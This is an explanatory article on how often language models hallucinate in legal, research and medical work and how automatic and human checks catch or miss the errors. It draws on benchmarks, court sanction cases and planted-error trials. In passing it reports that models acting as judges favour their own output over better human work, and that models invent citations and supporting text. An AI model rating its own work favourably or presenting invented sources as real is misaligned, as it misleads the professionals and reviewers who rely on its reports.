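Fable 5.2, the leader on closed-book questions, came thirteenth here. It averaged three material hallucinations for every four tasks, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about one for every 17. If Fable's hallucinations were spread randomly across tasks, about half of its documents would contain at least one. They may well cluster in the harder tasks, which would leave fewer documents affected.

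Hallucinations aren't the only reason for the low scores. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly ever hallucinated on a point that mattered, but its final score was only 15%. Meeting 94% of the criteria would still leave three or four unmet on a memorandum with 57. One of those could be the need to mention a change-of-ownership clause. An omission like that is in some ways harder to catch than an invented clause, because there is no false sentence for a reviewer to look up.

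Fable 5.2 also ranked low in a separate run of the benchmark, Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), where it came 37th of 44 models and passed 5% of tasks. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27%, though it met 96% of the individual criteria, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16%. Vals AI used different graders and software and scored only the criteria, with no extra penalty for hallucinations, so its percentages can't be compared with those in the table. Because this run had no such penalty, Fable 5.2's low rank in it must have other causes as well.

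Language models did the grading in both cases, and they can miss errors too, so I would trust the large differences, such as 0.06 versus 0.75, much more than the exact rates.

### Errors in research work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

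A second round in November included newer models, and people graded the work by hand. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center.

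Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks and much worse on Harvey's. Both tests used realistic assignments, but both are small. A firm can't pick the most reliable model from someone else's results and should try the candidates on its own kind of work.

The weaknesses Hong describes are mostly failures of judgment. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. A draft can have all of these faults and still contain no false statements, so fact-checking won't reveal them.

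Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, reached a similar conclusion after trying Fable 5.2 before its release. He wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) that the remaining gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That may be true of many tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the same model's legal results, where graders who had the source documents found 0.75 material hallucinations per task. People who read only the finished document can easily miss such errors, so a good general impression of a model is weak evidence that they are rare.

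### Whether stated confidence is a guide

Users would have much less to check if a model could reliably tell them which answers to doubt. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in microbiology in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, using models released between 2023 and 2025. They asked models to rate their knowledge of a bacterial species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to reply "NA" if the species wasn't real or they had no information about it.

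When the models then described traits of real species, such as whether they form spores, the descriptions with higher confidence ratings tended to be more accurate. The researchers concluded that the ratings can help decide which descriptions to trust first.

The researchers also made up 200 species names, such as "Solispira lumina" and "Mycobacterium ferrum", and asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each. The correct reply was always "NA". GPT-5-nano did best, claiming some knowledge of only 0.5% of the invented species. GPT-5 claimed some knowledge of 2.5%, and a small Llama model did worst, at 92%. Overall, about a third of the replies gave a rating instead of "NA".

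GPT-5-nano, like Gemini 4 Argon, avoided false claims partly by being more cautious about everything. When asked about real species, it replied "NA" about twice as often as other models did.

The same rating also means different things from different models. Of 3,884 real species, GPT-4 rated its knowledge as extensive for 111, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave that rating for 1,391. Münch and colleagues compared the ratings with the number of Google results for each species, a rough measure of how much there was to know. GPT-4's ratings followed that number fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.70), but GPT-4o-mini's followed it much less closely (0.36). All 22 models in this part of the study gave the same rating for only 91 species.

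Even the wording of the question can change the result. One Llama model accepted 98% of the invented names when the researchers used a short prompt, and 74% when they used a long one that explained what each rating meant.

AA-Omniscience provides newer but cruder evidence. Its instructions are to answer only if confident, so every definite answer is in effect a claim to be confident. In November 2025, about 56% of GPT-5's definite answers were wrong. In December 2026, the figure was 13% for Fable 5.2 and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The questions changed in between, but confident answers from the best current models are clearly much more reliable than those from the best models a year earlier.

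Models judge longer work less reliably. Hong reports that in Epoch's November test, they preferred their own output to better work by people. A model's judgment that its own memorandum is sound should therefore count for less than its confidence about a single fact.

A professional can still use a model's stated confidence to decide what to check first. If the model marks five of forty citations as doubtful, it makes sense to start with those, but the other 35 still need checking. At a 4% error rate, the rate for Gemini 4 Argon's definite answers, one or two of those 35 would be wrong.

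## What automatic checks catch and miss

A model's own confidence ratings can't replace checking, but software can do some of it. Software can fetch documents for the model to answer from, ask a question twice and compare the answers, have a second model look for mistakes, or look up each citation in a database. These checks expose many invented sources and guesses that change when a question is repeated. They are much worse at catching a real source that doesn't support the claim it is cited for, which is the more common failure when a model can search the web.

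### Retrieval and citations

A retrieval system typically splits its documents into passages, searches for the few that best match the question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with a link after each claim. This process does not guarantee that the linked passage supports the claim.

The search ranks passages by how well they match the question, so it may return a case that discusses the right subject at length but was decided on a different issue. It may also return a passage that contains one party's argument but ends before the court rejects it, leaving the rejection out of the model's input. Even with the whole case in its input, the model still writes by choosing likely tokens. It can add a detail that usually appears in such cases but is missing from this one, and put the link after the whole sentence, so the link appears to support that detail too.

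*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measured how passage length affected a small model that searches for sources and writes a report with citations. When the model received 400 characters of each source (about 70 words), the sources supported 45% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters, they supported 58%, which left about four in ten unsupported. Replacing the sources the model had found with the correct ones did not change the 58% figure. So for this model, seeing more of each source mattered more than having the right source. A larger model would probably do better.

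Magesh and colleagues reported in 2025 that commercial legal research tools had an error rate of 17% to 33%, which is still the usual baseline. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compares this with another study's figure of at least 58% for general-purpose models. The difference suggests that retrieval helped considerably. Both figures are now historical because the tools and models have changed.

Legal research assistants can still cite real cases for claims those cases don't support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described asking the Westlaw and Lexis assistants whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The assistant might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a case that supposedly accepts the defense under certain conditions. The case exists, but reading it shows that it holds no such thing. *Commit or Abstain?*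 reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and broader test that reuses some of Magesh and colleagues' legal questions. It has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and requires models to cite a source for every factual claim. Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Grading software then picks out individual claims, opens the cited sources in full, and checks whether each source is real and correctly identified and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming questions, the software judges each response as a whole.

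| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

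Web search cut the average rate by about a third for GPT-5.2 and by half for Opus 4.5, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. Both models now have successors, and the researchers deliberately chose obscure material, so these are not the rates to expect from a current model on ordinary questions.

The split between the two kinds of failure will probably last longer than the rates. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with search gave a missing or wrong source for 6.4% of its claims, down from 28.1% without search. But 52.6% of its claims failed overall, so about 46% cited a real, correctly identified paper that didn't support them. A perfect citation lookup would have caught only 12% of the bad claims from GPT-5.2 with search, compared with 37% without search. For Opus 4.5, it would have caught 24% with search and 46% without. Search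 removes most of the errors that a lookup can find, so someone who runs only a lookup on the output of a model with search will see few problems and may conclude that the output is sound.

One of the bad claims in HalluHard concerned SimpleQA, the test of factual questions described earlier. A model cited the correct paper, with the right title and authors, but wrote that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". That description sounds plausible for a paper about factual questions, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

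Fan and colleagues suspect such errors are common because titles appear all over the web, while the details of a paper appear mostly in its full text. The models also couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedia-type pages much more often than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which probably accounts for some of the difference between them. A buyer who compared only the two percentages might therefore choose a model because it cited easier sources.

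Reports from research agents, which search many web pages and write up the results, show the same pattern. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested the citations of 14 models. For the strongest models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model. A journalist who clicked each link and checked only that the page was on the right subject would approve many unsupported claims.

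This counts against the strongest form of the automatic-checks view, which depends on software being able to catch real sources that don't support the claim. Retrieval is still well worth having. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly. Fetching a web page nearly solves the problem when the page states a short answer outright. Errors are harder to prevent when the model has to report what a long document argues or combine several documents.

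Checking citations also can't reveal what an answer left out. In the test of the small research model, the search stage limited the model to citing about 40% of the relevant sources. A reader could verify every cited claim and never learn of the rest. Such omissions matter a great deal in products like Lexis+ AI's fifty-state surveys of statutes. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), the company advertises that these surveys turn weeks of research into minutes. If a survey omits a state's statute, there is no citation to check, so the lawyer would have to notice that the state is missing or search its code independently.

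### Comparing repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer the next time, so software can look for guesses by asking the same question several times and comparing the answers. It has to compare their meaning rather than their wording, since "60 days" and "sixty days" are the same answer.

Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues used to detect confabulations, groups the answers by meaning and then measures how widely they are spread over the groups. To decide whether two answers belong together, a program tests whether each one implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the spread is:

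$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Suppose the lawyer asks about the notice period ten times without attaching the contract and gets "30 days" six times, "60 days" twice, "sixty days" once and "90 days" once. Grouping by meaning gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits. (Counting "sixty days" as a separate answer would raise it to 1.57.) If all ten answers agreed, the entropy would be zero, and if all ten differed, it would be 3.32. The software flags a question when the entropy exceeds a threshold that the developer must choose.

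This check needs only the text of the answers, so it works even when the provider hides the token probabilities. Its weak point is the grouping step. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the usual grouping method is sensitive to the order of the answers and to mistakes in comparing pairs of them. Suppose a program compares each new answer with the first answer in each group. It treats "60 days" as equivalent to both "about two months" and "exactly 60 calendar days", but doesn't treat those two as equivalent to each other. If "60 days" comes first, all three answers go into one group. If "about two months" comes first, the program makes two groups, and the entropy is higher for the same three answers.

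A cruder method measures how similar two answers look overall. It may group "30 days" with "60 days" because both are about the same thing, and so miss the disagreement the lawyer needs to know about. Li and Du combine overall similarity with the implication test and let an answer belong partly to several groups. In their experiments, this gave steadier results, especially with few answers to compare.

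The method, like most of this work, is meant for short answers. Two drafts of a ten-page memorandum will always differ somewhere, so a program would first have to split each draft into claims and match them across drafts, and it can make mistakes at both steps.

The simplest version of the check is to ask a model the same question twice. Kalai and colleagues tried this on the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the software kept the first answer, and otherwise it replied that it didn't know. This lowered the accuracy of all four models but also removed a large share of the wrong answers.

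The published table doesn't list wrong answers separately, but it gives each model's accuracy and its score when every wrong answer loses a point. That score is the share right minus the share wrong, so subtracting it from the accuracy gives the share wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro, this is 0.71 − 0.43 = 0.28 without the check and 0.61 − 0.52 = 0.09 with it. Per 100 questions, the software therefore let through 61 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so about 13% of the answers that passed (9 out of 70) were wrong.

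| Model | Right, before and after the check | Wrong, before and after | Wrong share of answers given, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 28%, 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 47%, 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 49%, 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 45%, 37% |

(Because the published scores have only two decimal places, the shares of wrong answers could be off by about a point.)

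For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, the check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers. That is a large improvement for very little engineering, though it takes three requests instead of one. For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right one does good. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so a wrong answer would have to do at least about half as much harm as a right one does good.

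The answers that passed were still wrong too often to use unchecked. When GPT-5 gave the same answer twice, that answer was wrong one time in four. For about a third of the three models' wrong answers, the model judged a second answer consistent with the first. Some of these were probably stable errors, which no number of repetitions would expose. Others may have been guesses that happened to agree, or answers that the model wrongly judged to match.

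The check helped Opus 4.5 least. The model already declined to answer about a third of the questions, and the check removed only a third of its wrong answers. A cautious model may mostly decline when it is unsure, which would leave the errors it makes consistently. If so, comparing answers will catch a smaller share of the errors of more cautious models. This is a guess based on one model, and developers have since released successors to all four models.

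Users who try this by hand should start a new conversation for the second attempt, because otherwise the first answer is part of the model's input and makes a repeat more likely. In HalluHard, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies.

### A second model as checker

Many products have a second model review the first model's work. This helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes. Their agreement is strong evidence that an answer is correct if they fail independently, but almost no evidence if both learned the same misconception from similar training text.

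Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which two models each judge whether a list of claims is true. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1 p_2\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

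Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are unrelated, $\rho$ is zero and both models accept 0.5% of the false claims. In the worst case, the weaker model also accepts every false claim the better one accepts, so both accept 5%, ten times as many. With a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, both accept about 2.1%. The second model still catches most of the first one's mistakes, but about four times as many get through as would if their errors were unrelated.

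*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that hundreds of models from public leaderboards often made the same mistakes. On a question with four options, two models that chose their wrong answers at random would pick the same one a third of the time. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For one model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them. Those two models were both wrong on about 22% of all the questions. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors. Using better models to both write and check text should therefore reduce the number of mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be common to both models.

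A common precaution is to pick a checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, using probes, which are small programs that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across particular pairs, so the choice of models matters a lot, but not mainly because of who made them. A checker's accuracy on the kind of claim in question is a better guide than its developer.

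The same study found that, in the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false. The models judged ready-made claims, but Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors overlap more when one model checks another's text, as usually happens at work.

Adding more checkers has limited value for the same reason. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. They also cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models acting as judges prefer their own text, as the models in Epoch AI's November test did. Using one model as both writer and reviewer adds this bias to the problem of shared errors.

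Users can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer by asking each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "the notice period is more than 45 days" and "the notice period is 45 days or less". Exactly one of these is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are as consistent as correct ones. In the written answers that Gorbett and colleagues studied, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes.

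A checker that is given the source can compare two texts instead of recalling facts from its training, so the misconceptions it shares with the model it is checking should matter less. HalluHard's grading software works this way, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Fan and colleagues had two graduate students check more than 120 claims about research papers by hand. The software agreed with them on whether the reference was right for 97% of the claims, and on whether the source supported the claim for 88%. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the second set of judgments, so the software came fairly close to a human reviewer. An older program that reads only search-result snippets agreed with the students 82% of the time.

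An 88% agreement rate is useful, but in a check of forty citations, about five verdicts would still differ from a careful reader's. Some would be false alarms and others would be missed errors.

Automatic checkers do worse on harder material. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert errors into human-written peer reviews of computer science papers, for example by changing a number or inventing a comparison. Checkers had to find the errors using passages from the reviewed paper. This is difficult because reviews mix factual claims with opinions, and the evidence may be scattered over several sections and tables. On whole reviews, four ready-made detection programs did barely better than chance. Among the retrieval-based checkers that relied on prompting alone, the best was a general model with worked examples in its instructions. It was right 82% of the time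 when judging one sentence at a time.

The value of 82% accuracy depends on how rare errors are. Suppose 50 of a report's 1,000 sentences are wrong, and the checker correctly identifies 82% of the wrong sentences and 82% of the correct ones. It flags 41 of the wrong sentences and misses 9. It also flags 171 correct ones, so someone would have to look into 212 sentences to find 41 errors.

Lin and colleagues got much better results by training a checker specifically on peer reviews. It found every error that experts had marked in a set of authentic reviews. An organization that produces many documents of one type might train its own checker, but it would first need a large collection of labeled errors.

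### Fixed rules

Ordinary software can settle some questions without a language model. It applies the same rule every time, so a team that has tested it can rely on the result, but each rule settles only a narrow question.

| Check | What it settles | An error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | Whether a case with this name, citation, court and date exists | A false account of what the case decided |
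| Text search for a quotation | Whether these exact words appear in the document | Words from a dissenting opinion, or from a clause that a later amendment replaced |
| Recalculation | Whether the result follows from the inputs | A wrong input |
| Software test | Whether a program gives the expected result in the cases that the test covers | A fault in any other case, or a wrong expectation |

Even a citation lookup can appear to confirm a fake case. One of the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca* was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly from a federal appeals court in 2018. UNC Law Library notes that there is a real but unrelated case called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, which a New York federal court decided in 2008. A search that accepted a close match on the name could return the real case and appear to confirm the fake one. Westlaw and Lexis have also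 both occasionally linked a fake case to a real one because the invented citation number belonged to the real case. A lookup should therefore require the name, number, court and year all to match.

Lexis plans to label several types of fabrication, and automatic checks catch only some of them. A strict lookup catches a fictional citation or a fictional case name attached to a real citation. A text search catches a fictional quotation attributed to a real case, like the one a federal appeals court discussed in *D'Ambrosio v. Meta Platforms* in 2026. Neither catches a fictional holding attributed to a real case with the correct name and citation.

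The lookup misses this last error because it only compares the case's name, number, court and date with a record, and those are all correct. It doesn't check the description of the case, which is false. Searching the text of the decision doesn't help either, because lawyers normally paraphrase a court's holding. To judge whether the description is fair, someone has to read the decision, either a person or another language model with the error rates described above.

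Even an accurate description of a legal authority may not make a claim reliable. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the proceedings. Software using fixed rules can read the court and the date from the record and flag an Ohio decision in a brief about Missouri law, but it can't determine whether a ruling on a preliminary motion supports an argument about a final judgment.

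A lookup is a narrow check, but it would prevent a lot of trouble. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a public tracker of court matters in which AI hallucinations played a part. The tracker has 2,203 entries, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. Where the problem was a nonexistent case, a lookup would have exposed it in seconds. UNC Law Library notes that such counts include only people who were caught and whose court reported it.

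Text search can check quotations from contracts and reports as well as cases. If a summary quotes clause 9, software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the contract. It should ignore line breaks and the style of quotation marks, or it will flag accurate quotations as errors. It should also report where it found the words, because an exact quotation can still mislead. The contract might follow "sixty days' written notice" with "except as Schedule 2 provides", and Schedule 2 might specify 30 days. A lawyer who reads that part of the contract will probably notice the exception.

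Recalculation catches arithmetic slips in dates, totals and percentages, but it misses wrong inputs. If a letter says that a 30-day notice period that began on 1 March ends on 31 March, a date calculator will give the same date. The letter is still wrong if the contract provides for 60 days, because the period then ends on 30 April. Each number used in a calculation therefore needs its own check against a source.

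Programmers have an advantage over lawyers because they can run the output. HalluHard counted invented software packages, invented parts of real packages, and functions or settings that don't exist. For example, a model might call "read_jsonl" in pandas, a popular Python package for handling data, but pandas has no function of that name. Running the code exposes most of these errors. Trying to install or load a package that doesn't exist will normally fail at once.

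Invented functions were more common than invented packages, and they are somewhat easier to miss. In a language such as Python, a call to a function that doesn't exist causes an error only when the program reaches that line. If the line handles a rare case, such as an empty file, and no test covers it, the program can work for months before it fails. Invented packages carry a different risk, because somebody may have published a malicious package under the invented name. The installation then succeeds and runs that person's code. The programmer should confirm that a package is the intended one before installing it.

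A test also has to expect the right result. Suppose a firm has a model write a program that calculates notice deadlines, and the model counts from the day after service, but the contract says to count from the day of service. If the same model writes the tests, it will probably make the same mistake in them, and the program will pass.

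## What human reviewers catch and miss

A person usually has to judge whether a real decision or report supports the sentence that cites it, because software still gets this wrong too often. Court orders describe many errors missed by the people responsible for catching them, mostly because nobody opened the source. Experiments with planted errors are in some ways more worrying, because physicians and consultants accepted many wrong answers even though they were trying to get the right ones.

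### The court record

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline passenger sued over an injury. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the brief without reading the cases it cited. The airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find several of those cases. When the judge asked for copies, the passenger's lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had written.

The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023, largely because of how the lawyers behaved after that warning. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith, citing "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court" (quoted by Vaquill, 2026, a company that sells legal data).

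Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions involving invented or distorted material from AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 came from the United States. Vaquill counted the American entries that involve a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 so far. Another 885 involve people representing themselves.

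The database counts only detected errors, so it can't give an error rate. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are, or how many contain a fake that no one noticed.

In an invented example, lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 1% contain a fake case, and courts notice a fifth of those. The database gains 200 entries. The next year, lawyers file 300,000, 0.5% contain a fake, and courts notice two-fifths of those. The database gains 600 entries, three times as many, even though the error rate has halved. The real growth probably reflects both more use of AI and more judges looking for fakes, but the database doesn't show how much each contributed.

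Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. In one entry from January 2026, a California federal court declined to impose sanctions because the lawyer had taken a nonexistent citation from Bloomberg Law, an established research service.

The database also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Of the 50 newest entries in a copy from early 2026, 47 list at least one fabricated case or exhibit. None lists a misrepresented source as the only problem, although misrepresentation is the more common error when a model can search the web. A judge can detect a fabricated case just by searching for it, but has to read a real case to see that a brief misdescribes it. This suggests that many briefs misdescribe real cases without anyone noticing, though part of the gap may arise because courts are less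 likely to blame AI for a misreading.

Pfefferkorn's *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford analysis of 114 American cases up to October 2025, found that most of the firms involved were small. Of the 129 firms and offices, half were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defense in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. Half of those involved ChatGPT, but six involved Westlaw's AI tools.

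These numbers don't show whether large firms check better, because the analysis doesn't compare them with how many briefs each kind of firm files, and small practices make up most of the American profession. Large firms may check better, since they have more staff to do it, and Pfefferkorn describes how heavy caseloads and limited support make checking harder for small firms. But two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers also appear in the sample.

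### Signatures without reading

In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned all four lawyers in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees. Two filings from the city and one from its opponent cited a total of six nonexistent cases. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had prepared the filings with an AI tool and verified none of the cases. The filings then went out under the signature of a local lawyer who had not checked them.

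The judge found the fake citations after failing to locate the cases. All four lawyers first learned from the court's order that their own filings contained fakes, and the order mentions no objection from either side to the other's citations. The drafter and a second signatory had therefore missed each fake, and it seems the two opposing lawyers had too, although they stood to gain by exposing it.

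The city's drafter must have had warning. Her firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify the software's output, and most of the training courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. In her first account, she said the software's builder had designed it for the states where her firm usually practiced, which did not include Mississippi.

She also stressed that her legal propositions were correct even though the cases were fake. The judge gave her no credit for this and adopted an Alabama court's description of a similar outcome as a "stroke of pure luck". The Alabama court worried that leniency would tempt lawyers who were already confident of their conclusion. This is a problem for review because people have the least reason to open a source when they already agree with the claim.

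The other drafter told the court she hadn't known AI could invent cases, but the judge did not believe her. Two months after apologizing at the hearing, she filed two documents containing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court. She is only one lawyer, but she had been clearly warned. The Mississippi court fined the four lawyers between $1,000 and $3,500 each, removed them from the case and barred the two drafters from appearing in that court for two years. It had already canceled the trial, and both clients had to find new lawyers.

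Sometimes the second person to sign a document has no time to check it, even though the signature implies a second review. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, the local lawyer said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two lawyers but not on him.

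A case in Delaware's Court of Chancery shows that a reviewer can fail even after someone has pointed out the mistake. On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026) filed a brief that he had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day.

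The correction removed the quotation marks from false statements of law but kept the statements. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the entities they serve. *Perconti* is a real case about someone's use of corporate funds for personal benefit, and Vice Chancellor Will found no such idea in it. Neither a citation lookup nor a search for false quotations would have caught the error, because the case exists and the sentence no longer contained a false quotation.

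An Oregon federal court considered a similar repair in December 2025. According to Vaquill, it held that deleting fake cases while leaving the statements of law in place was not a correction. Both times, the lawyers removed the part that an opponent could easily show was false but kept the claim that needed a source.

The Delaware lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) reports that he was leading a trial of the tool, had asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The firm's policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training. In November, the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but spared the firm because of those safeguards.

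Ben Green warned of something similar in government, where a policy of human oversight can protect an institution without catching the error. But the court had a reason to be lenient, since a firm that gets no credit for having a policy has less reason to write one.

Opponents caught the errors in *Mata* and *Leiske*, and they have a strong incentive to look. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a California case in which the plaintiff's lawyer spotted defective citations in the defendant's motion, and the court awarded fees for that work. But opponents aren't a dependable check either. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noticed false citations in a 2025 motion and waited to see whether the other side would use false citations too. The other side didn't, but it flagged only one invented quotation in the motion.

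### A consulting report and a scientific conference

Other professions have no opponent with a right to reply, so errors can last longer. The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a welfare compliance system and published the review in July 2025. The Associated Press reported that the review cited nonexistent academic work and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund the last installment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model. The government department said the review's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

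Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors by reading the published report. The first one he noticed was a book attributed to a law professor he knew of, with a title outside her field. A reader who didn't know her field would have found the author and title plausible. But a search of a library catalog would have exposed the error, and the consultants or the department could have done that without knowing her field.

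Peer review has also let invented references through. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detection software, reported about 100 of them in roughly 50 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Several reviewers had read each paper, but they were volunteers working through a large number of submissions, and their main task was to judge the research rather than the bibliography.

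About 1% of the papers had a reference that GPTZero confirmed as fake. NeurIPS replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's findings, which is true. But reviewers who passed a reference without looking for the cited paper couldn't know whether the authors had read it or whether it supported the claim.

### Trials with planted errors

These incidents mainly show what happens when nobody checks. To measure how often people miss errors they have the information to catch, researchers plant mistakes and compare participants' answers.

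*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, held between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

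Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each participant was in, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

Those averages understate the damage because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If these physicians did as well as the others on the three unaltered cases, their 76.1% average implies that they got only about 62% of the altered ones right, or about 54% using the adjusted gap. They still rejected the bad advice, or never looked at it, more than half the time. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those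 who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it measured how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice, but not how they would have done alone. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals did make that comparison. According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without help, while correct ones made them much more accurate.

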